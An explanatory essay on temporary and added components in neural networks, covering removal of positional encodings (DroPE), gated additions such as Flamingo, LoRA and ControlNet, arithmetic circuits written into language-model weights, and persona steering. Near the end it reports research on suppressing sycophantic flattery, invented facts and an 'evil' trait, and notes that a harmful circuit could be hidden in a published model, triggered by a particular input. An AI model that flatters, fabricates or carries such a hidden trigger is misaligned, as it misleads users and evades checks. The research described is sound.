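A part that helps a small learner and holds back a large one can also help early in a single training run and hold the learner back later. At the start, the learner has learned almost nothing, so even a rough rule improves it. Later, the learner could do without the rule, but the rule's errors still affect it, and it may have come to depend on the rule. Designers can try to keep the early benefit and avoid the later harm by using a temporary component, which is present for part of training and then removed or faded out.

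Removing a built-in part too early deprives the learner of help it still needs, while removing it too late leaves little training in which to adjust. The agent that reached its goal in only 38.7% of tests without its safety filter had no training after the filter was removed.

A well-measured example is the signal for word order in language models, which some developers remove late in training.

### What a positional encoding does

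A transformer relates the tokens of a text to each other through units called attention heads. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and a list called a key for each token so far. To get each token's score, it multiplies the query and that token's key number by number and adds up the products. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the same exponential rule the beacon-seeking agents used to choose their actions, and passes on a weighted average of information from those tokens. This calculation doesn't use the tokens' positions, so if someone shuffled the earlier tokens, a single layer would give the same result for the last one.

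A positional encoding supplies the missing information. The usual one is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating two arrows by the same angle doesn't change their score, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens. The designer fixes a different rotation speed for each pair. The fastest pair turns about 57 degrees per token, while the slowest may need tens of thousands of tokens for a full turn.

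### Why training is slower without it

A transformer can in principle do without positional encodings. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the first token attends to one token and the tenth to ten, and the model can infer positions from that difference. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) asked why models without positional encodings still learn more slowly.

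Their simplest case is a text that repeats one token. Without a positional encoding, all the keys are the same, so with four tokens each gets a weight of 25%, whatever the head has learned. Changing the parameters that produce queries and keys doesn't change the output, so their gradient is zero and training can't adjust them. If the head instead uses RoPE, with a single pair of dimensions that rotates by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token, and its query and key are identical vectors of length 1 before rotation, the scores are the cosines of the distances. The weights are then about 50%, 31%, 12% and 7%, from the nearest token to the furthest. The head already favours recent tokens, and training can strengthen or weaken that preference.

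The tokens in a real text differ, but an untrained model represents each one by small random numbers, so their representations are nearly alike. Gelberg and colleagues proved that this similarity carries through the layers of a model without positional encodings. If the representations start within a small distance ε of their average, then with high probability an attention head's preference for any position is at most a constant times ε. The same kind of bound applies to the gradients that could increase this preference, so attention to particular positions develops slowly at first. Measurements on untrained models agreed with the theory, showing much smaller gradients without RoPE towards attending to the current or previous token, two common patterns. The gap widened in deeper layers.

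A little rotation seems to be enough for the early benefit. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) found that rotating as little as 10% of the numbers in each query and key could match full RoPE, while rotating none slowed training and could cause sudden jumps in error.

### Why it fails on longer texts

The slowest rotations cause trouble when a text is longer than any used in training. In a head with 64 numbers per query and the usual settings, the slowest pair turns by about 0.00013 radians per token. Over a training text of 2,048 tokens, it turns by at most 16 degrees. Over 16,384 tokens, it turns by up to 125 degrees, and the model has not been trained to interpret scores at such angles.

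The standard repair is to slow these rotations. For a text eight times as long, the slowest pairs turn at an eighth of their old speed, which keeps them within 16 degrees. But heads that match particular content rely mainly on the slow pairs, so the change shifts their attention to the wrong tokens. Gelberg and colleagues tested YaRN, a popular method of this kind, without training the model further. The model behaved much as if the text had been cut to the training length. It still predicted the next word well, but it couldn't retrieve information from far back.

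### Removing the encoding near the end

Gelberg and colleagues' method, DroPE, removes the encoding from every layer at once and then continues training briefly on texts of the original length. In their main experiment, they trained a model with about half a billion weights for 14,000 steps with RoPE and 2,000 without it. The total was the same as for an ordinary model, so removing the encoding required no extra training.

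They also varied when they removed the part. The table gives each model's perplexity on new text of the usual length. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

| When the encoding was removed | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.77 |
| After 8,000 steps | 22.42 |
| After 14,000 steps | 21.73 |
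| Never (16,000 steps with it) | 21.72 |

The model that lost its encoding after 8,000 steps had four times as long to adjust as the one that lost it after 14,000, but still finished worse. The encoding must therefore have been helping well into the second half of training, long after the small initial slopes had stopped being the main obstacle. The experiment tested only two removal points between the extremes, so it doesn't show exactly when the encoding stops helping.

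Gelberg and colleagues tested the models by hiding four labelled numbers in irrelevant text twice as long as the training texts. When asked for the number with a given label, the DroPE model succeeded in 41.6% of trials, compared with 36.2% for a model that never had an encoding, 0.5% for RoPE with YaRN, and 0% for unmodified RoPE. When the question named several labels, the DroPE model scored 28.0% and the model that never had an encoding scored 9.2%. On a third version of the test, their scores were 23.3% and 21.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, given 500 trials.

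Removal also worked on models that other developers had already trained. SmolLM, a model with 360 million weights trained on 600 billion tokens, recovered more than 95% of its performance on ordinary tests within 5 billion tokens of retraining after its encoding was removed. The next table compares DroPE with the best method that rescales the rotations. Each "hidden number" score is the success rate at finding a number in a long text, and the other scores are averages over long-text tasks.

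| Model and test | Best rescaling method | DroPE |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M, hidden number, 2 × training length | 48.3 | 74.9 |
| SmolLM-360M, hidden number, 4 × training length | 26.2 | 55.0 |
| SmolLM-360M, hidden number, 8 × training length | 16.5 | 52.2 |
| SmolLM-360M, all tasks in the LongBench collection | 13.1 | 13.8 |
| SmolLM-1.7B, three LongBench tasks | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama2-7B, three LongBench tasks | 21.9 | 26.1 |

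The DroPE models' advantage is large for finding a hidden number but small across the whole LongBench collection, so it doesn't carry over fully to tasks such as summarising and answering questions. These models also received extra training, 20 billion tokens for the two larger ones, which may explain some of the smaller gains.

DroPE also keeps a hand-set part, a factor that multiplies all attention scores and grows with the length of the text. As a text grows, each head's attention is spread over more tokens, and the factor counteracts this. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) derives a formula for the effect in a small model that copies one token. The correct token's weight is 1/(1 + (L − 1)r), where L is the length of the text and r is the average weight of a wrong token relative to the correct one. If r is 0.01, the correct token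 gets half of the attention in a text of 101 tokens but only 9% in one of 1,001. Gelberg and colleagues had to tune DroPE's factor separately for each kind of model, and for SmolLM it is about 1.21 at eight times the training length.

Developers have since adopted the method in larger projects. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it for a released model with 7 billion weights. On a standard set of long-text tests, the model scored 85.0 with DroPE and 76.9 with YaRN at about 64,000 tokens, but up to 16,000 tokens it scored 0.6 to 1.6 points lower with DroPE. Three quarters of its layers process the text in order and so carry information about position without RoPE. The model also trained on 100 billion tokens of long-text data after the removal, so its results don't show that a pure transformer could reach such lengths without long training texts. *Reversible Foundations*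 (2026), a recipe for a model with 120 billion weights, removes the encoding before the last phase of training, when the training steps become very small. The model therefore still has some larger steps in which to adjust.

### Reasons to keep some of the encoding

*RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (Lévy, Videau and colleagues, 2026) suggests that removing the whole encoding may be unnecessary. The paper compares billion-weight models that differ only in their encoding, trained on texts of 4,096 tokens and tested on texts up to four times as long.

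| Encoding throughout training | Perplexity at positions 2,000–4,000 | Perplexity at positions 8,000–16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE, slowed-down version | 17.2–17.5 | above 450 |
| None | 21.0 | higher still |
| Fast rotations only | 17.2–17.5 | about 19 |
| Fast rotations, with slow ones that depend on content | 17.2–17.5 | about 19 |

The model that never had an encoding failed on long texts, so leaving out the encoding isn't enough to make a model handle them. Keeping only the fast rotations, which takes out just the part of the encoding that fails, worked much better and didn't require removing the whole encoding or retraining the model. Lévy and colleagues did not include a model that lost its encoding late in training, so the results don't show whether DroPE would do better or worse than keeping only the fast rotations.

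The slow rotations also helped in a test where the text linked a topic to a codeword, continued with 2,048 tokens of unrelated material, and then gave a wrong codeword just before the question. At the final layer, the model with slowed-down RoPE favoured the right codeword on 78% of prompts, compared with 17% for the model with only fast rotations and 3% for the model with no encoding. The version whose slow rotations depend on content reached 86%. A designer who judged the fast-rotation model by perplexity alone would have missed this loss.

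In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) permanently mixed heads with and without RoPE. In models with 376 and 776 million weights, three heads with RoPE for every one without usually gave the best results, both within the training length and beyond it. A larger share of heads without RoPE worsened results on long texts. They found that these heads roughly locate relevant passages but also pick up a lot of noise, which the heads with RoPE help to filter out.

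Experiments on small artificial tasks give mixed results. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) trained models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then changed the delay. Models without a position encoding performed best and models with RoPE worst, even though the texts were not longer than those in training. In Singh and colleagues' copying task, by contrast, RoPE still reached 83% accuracy at three times the longest training length. An encoding that learns a separate signal for each position fell from 100% to about 7%, close to chance, because its signals for later positions were untrained.

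In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared nine options, one of which was no encoding, on a wider range of tasks and found that none was best on every task. Models could match brackets nested to any depth on long inputs only without an encoding, and then in only one of five runs. They could look up what followed an earlier occurrence of a symbol when they used encodings based on distance. The case for removing an encoding therefore depends on what the model will have to do afterwards.

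### Image networks that can give up a built-in preference

Some years before DroPE, D'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) tried a similar idea on images in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*. A convolutional network has a built-in preference for nearby pixels, because each of its detectors covers one small patch. The researchers trained such a network for a while, then converted it into one that initially gave the same outputs but in which further training could let any pixel influence any unit.

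The converted network always ended up better than one of the same design that had never been convolutional. If it was converted partway through training, it also beat the original convolutional network. Training after the conversion changed the network only slightly, so the early restriction had led it to a good solution that unrestricted training didn't find. The method was impractical because the converted networks were enormous.

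In *ConViT* (2021), d'Ascoli and colleagues let training decide how much of the preference to keep. Each head in most layers of an image transformer combines two kinds of attention:

attention = g × (attention by position) + (1 − g) × (attention by content).

The position part starts out focused on nearby patches, like a convolution, and g starts at about 0.73. Training can then lower g separately for each head. When trained on 5% of a standard collection of photographs, this network classified 47.8% of test images correctly, compared with 34.8% for a similar transformer without the preference for nearby patches. With the whole collection, the figures were 81.4% and 79.9%. The preference helped most when data was scarce, as the built-in quarter-turns did, but it didn't reduce accuracy on the full collection, perhaps because training could remove it.

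### Early conditions can leave lasting effects

These results suggest that early training can matter more than its share of total training time. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) tested this directly in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, inspired by animals whose sight never fully develops if something blocks it early in life. They trained an image classifier on blurred pictures and later switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond roughly the first 40 to 60 passes through the data, the network never fully recovered, and its final error could be up to three times as high. Training first on upside-down pictures did not cause this lasting damage.

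A temporary component can have lasting benefits for the same reason. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) studied standard measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. Removing them after an early phase of training made little difference to the final result, and introducing them only after that phase brought no benefit.

A good built-in part may provide a lasting benefit early in training, but a bad one may do damage that removing it can't repair. A reflex that keeps a robot out of half its arena during early training limits its experience much as the blur does. These studies didn't test reflexes, though, and the different outcomes for blurred and upside-down pictures show that some early handicaps are harmless. The first phase of training also isn't the only one that matters, since in the DroPE results removal halfway through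 training was still too early.

### Three ways to withdraw a part

**Abrupt removal with retraining** is the simplest method, because the part's strength doesn't have to be adjustable. It requires a learner that can take over the part's job, suitable training data, and a period in which poor performance does no harm. A language model can make bad predictions for a few thousand steps without risk, but a robot that suddenly loses its collision reflex should relearn in a simulator.

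The retraining can also go wrong. Gelberg and colleagues retrained SmolLM at three step sizes. The largest steps gave the best result, a perplexity of about 12, but only with an added operation that limits the size of queries and keys. Without it, training became unstable and perplexity ended above 500. Medium steps worked well with or without the operation. After removing a part, a designer therefore has to choose steps large enough for the model to adapt but small enough to keep training stable.

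Withdrawing a part gradually avoids the shock of removing it all at once, but the part's influence must be able to shrink smoothly, and the designer must estimate well how fast the learner will improve. The robots that corrected their base policy only where it was unsure did worse when the limit on corrections faded too fast, and also when it never faded completely. A schedule can instead follow a measurement. The fear reflex, for example, lost weight as the agent's predictions improved.

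The arbitration rule can also make a gradual withdrawal abrupt. Suppose a reflex and a network both send commands to the wheels, and only the command with the higher priority is carried out. If the network's priority is 0.5 and the designer lowers the reflex's priority from 0.9 to 0 in equal steps, the reflex keeps full control until its priority falls below 0.5, then loses it all at once. Mixing the two outputs in changing proportions would avoid this.

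Liu and colleagues give an example of a limit that needs loosening partway through training. Some layers of their models could use only the most recent 128 tokens. In early training on short texts, narrow windows led to better results on longer texts than wide ones did. But when training moved on to texts of 32,000 tokens, the narrow window became a problem, because training changed the windowed layers most, although they couldn't reach far enough back to use the longer text. Widening the window to 2,048 tokens at that stage worked best at both model sizes tested.

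The third way is to learn the part's weight during training, as in *ConViT*. Different heads can then keep different amounts of the part, and nobody has to decide when to withdraw it. In Lévy and colleagues' best encoding, each head also learns how strongly its slow rotations should follow position, and fixing that strength by hand made results worse.

A gate that starts almost fully open learns slowly because its slope is small. The usual gate formula, g = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)), has a slope of g(1 − g) with respect to the adjustable number λ. This slope is about 0.20 at *ConViT*'s starting value of g = 0.73 but only 0.01 at g = 0.99, so λ initially changes about 20 times more slowly in a gate that starts at 0.99, given the same training signal.

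Even a responsive gate changes only if the part does harm during training. Positional encodings do harm on texts longer than the training texts. At the training length, perplexity was 21.73 with the encoding removed and 21.72 with it kept, so a learner able to switch the encoding off would have gained almost nothing by doing so. Gelberg and colleagues removed it because they knew the model would be used on longer texts than the training data contained. For a learner to switch off such a part itself, some of its training has to take place under the conditions in which the part fails.

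## Can a part be added to a trained model without damaging it?

A language model that loses its position encoding needs more training because the rest of the network had adapted to the encoding. Adding a part to a trained model causes a similar problem, because it changes the signals that later layers learned to work with.

Adding a part to a trained model can damage the model even if the part outputs only zeros. Before each layer, most language models divide each number in their list of internal signals by the root mean square of the list. The list (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54 and becomes (0.85, 1.13). If a designer appends two zeros to make room for a new part, the root mean square falls to 2.5, and 3 and 4 become 1.2 and 1.6, which are 41% too large.

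Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, ran into this problem when widening two small language models to hold an arithmetic circuit. In Qwen 3.5 4B, the list grew from 2,560 numbers to 5,115. Multiplying the old signals by √(2,560/5,115) cancels the 41% increase. With this correction, the model answered 92.7% of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 93.0% for the original. Without it, accuracy fell to 38.5%, although the circuit has nothing to do with science questions.

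### Starting at zero

The zero-initialised gate is a more general precaution. The modified network computes

output = old output + g × new part,

where g starts at zero, so nothing changes at first. The robots whose learned corrections started at zero used the same idea.

A new part can learn even if it is multiplied by a number g that starts at zero, as long as g is trained too. Suppose the part is a single weight w times an input x = 2, and that raising the output slightly would raise the training score at a rate of 0.4. The slope for g is then 0.4 × wx, or 0.8w, so training can move g away from zero if w is not zero. The slope for w is 0.4 × gx, which is zero at first but becomes nonzero once g has moved.

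| Starting values | Slope for g | Slope for w |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0, w = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| g = 1, w = 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| g = 0, w = 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, g can change at first but w can't. With a step size of 0.1, g becomes 0.04, the slope for w rises to about 0.03, and from then on both can change. In the second case, w changes first. In the third, neither ever changes, because changing one of the two zeros leaves their product at zero. A designer should therefore set one factor to zero and give the other an ordinary starting value.

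### Flamingo, LoRA and ControlNet

Flamingo, a DeepMind model that answers questions about pictures, made this kind of gate well known. To build it, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) took a language model that had processed only text, froze its weights, and inserted new layers that bring in information from an image. They multiplied each new layer's output by tanh(α), where α starts at zero. The tanh curve passes through zero with a slope of 1 and levels off at 1 and −1, so the gate can respond fully from the first step but can't grow without limit.

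They tested their choices on a version with about three billion weights. To get an overall score, they divided the result on each of five image and video tests by the best published result for that test and averaged the five ratios.

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full design | 70.7 |
| New layers at every fourth position only | 68.8 |
| No zero-initialised gate | 66.5 |
| Language model trained further instead of frozen | 62.7 |
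| Language model trained from scratch | 57.8 |

Removing the gate lowered the score by 4.2 points and made training unstable. Unfreezing the language model lowered it by 8.0 points, which Alayrac and colleagues attribute to the model losing what it had learned from text. The gate protects the old network only at the start, since training can then change g to suit the new task, while freezing protects the old weights throughout. Freezing also makes the addition reversible, because setting every gate back to zero restores the original model exactly. But these scores come from tasks with pictures, so they don't show how well Flamingo kept its other language skills while the gates were open.

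LoRA, a method from 2021, adds the product of two thin tables, A and B, to an existing table of weights. If the existing table is 4,096 by 4,096, thin tables with eight rows or columns have 65,536 weights between them, compared with 16.8 million in the original. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model's output is unchanged at first, but B has a nonzero gradient, so training can change it.

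ControlNet lets people steer an image generator with a sketch, an outline or a human pose. In *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) froze the generator Stable Diffusion and trained a copy of about half of it to process the sketch. One layer of zeros connects the sketch to the copy, and another connects the copy to the frozen generator. The copy also receives the picture that the generator is working on, so its output isn't zero and the second layer can learn. This avoids the deadlock in the last line of the table of slopes. *UniControl* (2023), which builds on this design, shows that the weights behind a layer of zeros receive no gradient until that layer has made its first update.

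When Zhang and colleagues replaced the zeros with random numbers, the results became about as poor as those of a much simpler version without the copy. They concluded that random signals early in training had destroyed what the copy inherited from Stable Diffusion. They judged the results from small batches of pictures, so this evidence is weaker than Flamingo's scores. With the zeros in place, the pictures stayed good throughout training, but they did not match the sketch for thousands of steps and then suddenly began to, in one example at step 6,133. A designer who stopped that run at step 5,000 would have wrongly concluded that the new part did not work.

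All three designs are still in use. *Generative Models* (2026) describes versions of ControlNet for newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) presents Flamingo as a template for adding vision to a frozen language model. LoRA is a standard way to fine-tune language models. Some newer additions, such as Engram's lookup tables, have a gate that changes with the context.

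### A calculator inside a language model

In these designs, training shapes the entire new part. If the part is a calculator, only the connections to it have to be learned, because its designer already knows exactly what it should do.

Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, put a calculator after the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, which they froze. The module works in three steps:

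1. A learned input stage finds the two numbers and the operation in the text and converts them to digits.
2. A fixed program does the calculation.
3. A learned output stage adds the result to the model's signals, with a separate gate for each token of the answer.

The calculator module runs once for each question, at the end of the user's message, so the model doesn't have to trigger it. If the result is irrelevant, the output gates can stay near zero.

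Ordinary training can't teach the input stage. If the most probable digit is a 7, making it slightly less probable still gives a 7, so the calculator's answer doesn't change and the slope is zero. The safety filter likewise hid differences between unsafe actions from the learner. Dietz and Klakow therefore labelled each training example with the correct numbers and operation, and trained the input stage directly on these labels. They also fed the correct results to the output stage, so it could learn before the input stage was reliable.

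The module was compared with an ordinary added trainable component that had the same number of weights (17 million) and the same training data. The test covers arithmetic on numbers of up to five digits.

| Operation | Ordinary addition | Built-in calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 99% |
| Subtraction | 88% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 22% | 99% |
| Division | 75% | 98% |

The training set had only 10,000 examples, which favours the calculator, since a network would need far more to learn multiplication by itself. Dietz and Klakow also tried a hybrid that could pass information around the calculator as well as through it. It did worse than the calculator alone, and its results varied more. They suggest that the bypass learned to make rough guesses faster than the rest of the module learned to use the calculator, and that these guesses then interfered. A learner may not make full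 use of an exact part if it has an easier route.

Dietz and Klakow report that the module caused no interference on tasks without arithmetic, but they give no figures. Those tasks also had easily recognisable wording, so a gate could learn to stay shut largely by detecting it. Word problems, where the model must work out which calculation to do, remain untested.

### Circuits written directly into the weights

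Other researchers convert a program into weights. RASP is a programming language whose programs can run as the layers of a transformer. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained a language model to imitate three algorithms written in RASP. The model then did better than their baseline on inputs unlike its training examples, and they could read the program's variables from part of its internal signals.

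Sah's circuits need no training. He calculated the weights for addition, subtraction and multiplication of numbers of up to six digits and wrote them into Qwen and another small model, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B. A hand-designed detector activates the circuit only when the text contains an arithmetic problem in a suitable format. In 11,134 tests on other kinds of text, the detector never activated the circuit by mistake.

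| Share of sums answered correctly | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| LoRA, trained on 12,800 sums | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| Inserted circuit | 96.7% | 99.7% |

The LoRA training made Qwen worse at arithmetic. Adding the circuit left the models' other abilities almost unchanged. On 4,392 questions about mathematics, science, logic and medical research, Granite's score rose from 56.5% to 56.9% and Qwen's from 66.1% to 66.4%.

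A circuit can calculate correctly and still damage the model, depending on where it is placed. Sah also tried to make room for the circuit within Granite's existing 2,560 signals instead of adding new ones. The circuit still got 97.5% of sums right, but the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 14.3 to 1,742.8, so it could hardly write any more. The existing signals had no spare capacity that he could clear without retraining the model.

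A correct result can also do harm if its format is unfamiliar to the model. Granite normally writes numbers in tokens of up to three digits. An early version of the circuit wrote one digit per token, and the model's score on 60 school-level word problems fell from 68.3% to 36.7%. The circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that went from right to wrong, but Granite had rarely processed numbers in this form and treated some of them as decimals or as several separate numbers. When Sah changed the circuit to write the usual tokens, the score rose to 70.0%.

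Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, inserted a second language model, a small one that writes children's stories letter by letter, into a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights. They first trained the small model under strict limits on its arithmetic so that they could reproduce its calculations exactly in 40 new layers, which they placed in front of Qwen. A separate program decides when to use the story writer by prompting Qwen to answer whether the user wants a story and comparing its scores for "yes" and "no". The program sent all 30 story requests to the story writer, but also four of 30 other messages, including a request for a haiku and a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

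The new layers output exactly zero on ordinary text, so Qwen's answers should not have changed. But 15 of 16 test continuations matched the original's, and only 11 of 16 did in a version with a larger Qwen model. Chawla and Dhiman say the merged model matches the original only up to rounding, and a tiny difference can change a word when two candidates have nearly equal scores. They also compared the probabilities the original and merged models gave each possible next token. On a measure where 0 means identical, the average difference over the 16 prompts was below 0.0007 in both versions. The new layers barely changed Qwen's predictions on these prompts, though Chawla and Dhiman didn't run standard tests of its knowledge or reasoning.

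These experiments show that an exact part can coexist with a trained model, but not that inserting one is the best choice. In Sah's tests, a separate program that recognised the sums and sent them to Python got every one right without altering the model. Inserted circuits are mainly attractive where a model can't run outside programs. Sah also warns that someone could hide a harmful circuit in a published model, and that ordinary tests would miss it because it stays inactive until a particular input appears.

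### Adding a direction to a model's activity

A much smaller addition is a fixed list of numbers that a designer adds to the model's signals at one layer, which researchers call activation steering:

new signals = old signals + α × v.

The list v is a direction, and α sets how far to push the signals along it. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors used directions that correspond to character traits, such as flattery or a tendency to invent facts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find one. The researchers have the model write answers that show the trait and answers that don't, average its signals over each group, and subtract the average without the trait from the average with it. If the averages are (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 2) without it, v is (2, −1).

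To suppress a trait in a finished model, the designer subtracts v while the model writes. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used this method to suppress flattery and invented facts in three models. At the strongest setting, every trait score was below 6%. Coherence scores stayed above 89% in five of the six combinations of trait and model, but fell to 40% for invented facts in Llama-3.1-8B.

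Such damage may occur because the added vector v pushes the model's internal signals outside their usual range. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) splits a steering direction into a part within the model's normal activity and a part outside it, and tries to keep the outside part small because it may cause incoherence.

Developers who have to train a model on data that might teach it a bad trait can instead add the trait's direction during training and remove it afterwards. Two of the researchers behind persona vectors recommend this method because it preserves scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang and colleagues confirmed this, finding that MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as they increased the strength of the vector. They didn't measure MMLU for subtraction after training, so their results don't allow a direct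 comparison of the two methods on general ability. The trait scores don't allow a direct comparison either, because Tang and colleagues subtracted the vector from the original models, which showed little of either trait to begin with.

Adding the vector changed how often harmful requests succeeded, which MMLU doesn't measure. This table shows the effect of the direction for invented facts when the training data encouraged the model to make things up. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests that succeeded in a standard test.

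| Model | Trait score with vector | Harmful requests, no vector | Harmful requests, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The vector did much more to restore refusals than to stop the models from inventing facts. The training data had probably weakened refusals, and the vector seems to have counteracted this. The direction for flattery caused smaller changes, some increases and some decreases. In Llama, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The large ones show that a direction named after one trait can strongly affect another behaviour.

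### Why adding a trait during training can keep it out

Suppose a model's activity along the "evil" direction is 1, and the training data would be easiest to predict if it were 5. Ordinary training raises the activity towards 5. If a designer adds a vector that contributes 4 during training, the total is already 5, so training leaves the model's own activity at 1, and it is still 1 after the designer removes the vector. If the vector contributes 6, the total is 7 and training pushes the model's own activity down to −1, so it is lower than before once the vector is gone.

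The model doesn't learn the trait because the vector already supplies it. An agent became dependent on its safety filter in the same way, never learning to avoid obstacles because the filter did it. Here, though, the designer wants the behaviour to disappear when the vector is removed.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured this while training Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers. The gradient pushed the model's activity towards the evil direction without the vector and away from it with the vector. After training, they removed the vector. Compared with the original model, activity along the evil direction was 7.0 lower in the model trained with the vector and 5.7 higher in the one trained without it.

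On a scale of 0 to 100, the model's evil score was 91.7 after ordinary training and 33.3 after training with the vector at the most frequently used strength. At four and a half times that strength, it was 2.8. A random direction of the same length had almost no preventive effect, so the model wasn't just learning to behave badly when something unusual was present. The vector could also remove a trait that a model already had. A model that had trained on the same malicious answers scored 61 points lower after more training with the vector than without it.

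Grant and colleagues tested whether the push along this direction matters by reversing it during training, without adding any vector. This lowered the evil score after one round of malicious data from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing the push towards evil while the model trained on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7. But when they trained with the vector and deleted this part of the gradient, the score rose only from 23.6 to 43.2, so the vector must also protect the model in some other way.

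The protection isn't very selective. When every malicious answer in the data was in capital letters, the vector at its usual strength also reduced how much the model learned to write in capitals, from 99.4% to 50.8%. If training data teaches both a useful skill and a bad trait, the model may therefore learn less of the skill. The method also doesn't work for every trait. It lowered the score for invented facts only from 99.3 to 86.0, consistent with the weak effect Tang and colleagues found.

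### Later layers can offset a change

The layers after an added part also affect what it achieves. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated, even though no layers had been switched off during training.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single attention heads in models of several families and sizes and found the same effect, called self-repair. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one text to another. On some texts, later layers overcorrected.

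Rescaling before each layer is one reason a model partly recovers when a head is removed. Suppose two heads both favour the same next word, and their signals have sizes 3 and 4 at right angles to each other. Their combined length is 5, so dividing by it gives them strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, or 1.4 in total. If the first head is removed, the length falls to 4 and the second head's strength rises to 1. The total falls by 0.4 instead of 0.6, so rescaling makes up a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of neurons that help to repair the loss. It is still unclear why models repair such losses at all.

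These experiments removed parts instead of adding them, but rescaling also affects the old signals when a part is added. A new signal at right angles to the old ones increases the combined length, so rescaling shrinks the old signals. They shrink by about 0.5% if the new signal is a tenth as large as the old ones combined, and by 29% if it is equally large. A part that adds a small signal therefore does little damage through rescaling, but it may still disturb a layer that is sensitive to the signal's direction.

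If other kinds of self-repair also act on added parts, later layers could cancel some of a small part's effect, and the amount could vary between texts. Training can account for this when it adjusts a gate, because the adjustment depends on the gate's effect on the model's final output. A designer who sets a steering vector's strength by hand doesn't have this correction. Doubling the strength may more than double the effect once later layers can no longer offset it, so the designer needs to test several strengths on many kinds of text.

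Self-repair also complicates the usual test of whether a part matters, which is to switch it off and see what changes. If the score barely falls, the part may have done nothing, or later layers may have compensated for its absence. Measuring how much switching it off changes the signals just after the part, and how much it changes the final output, can help distinguish these cases.
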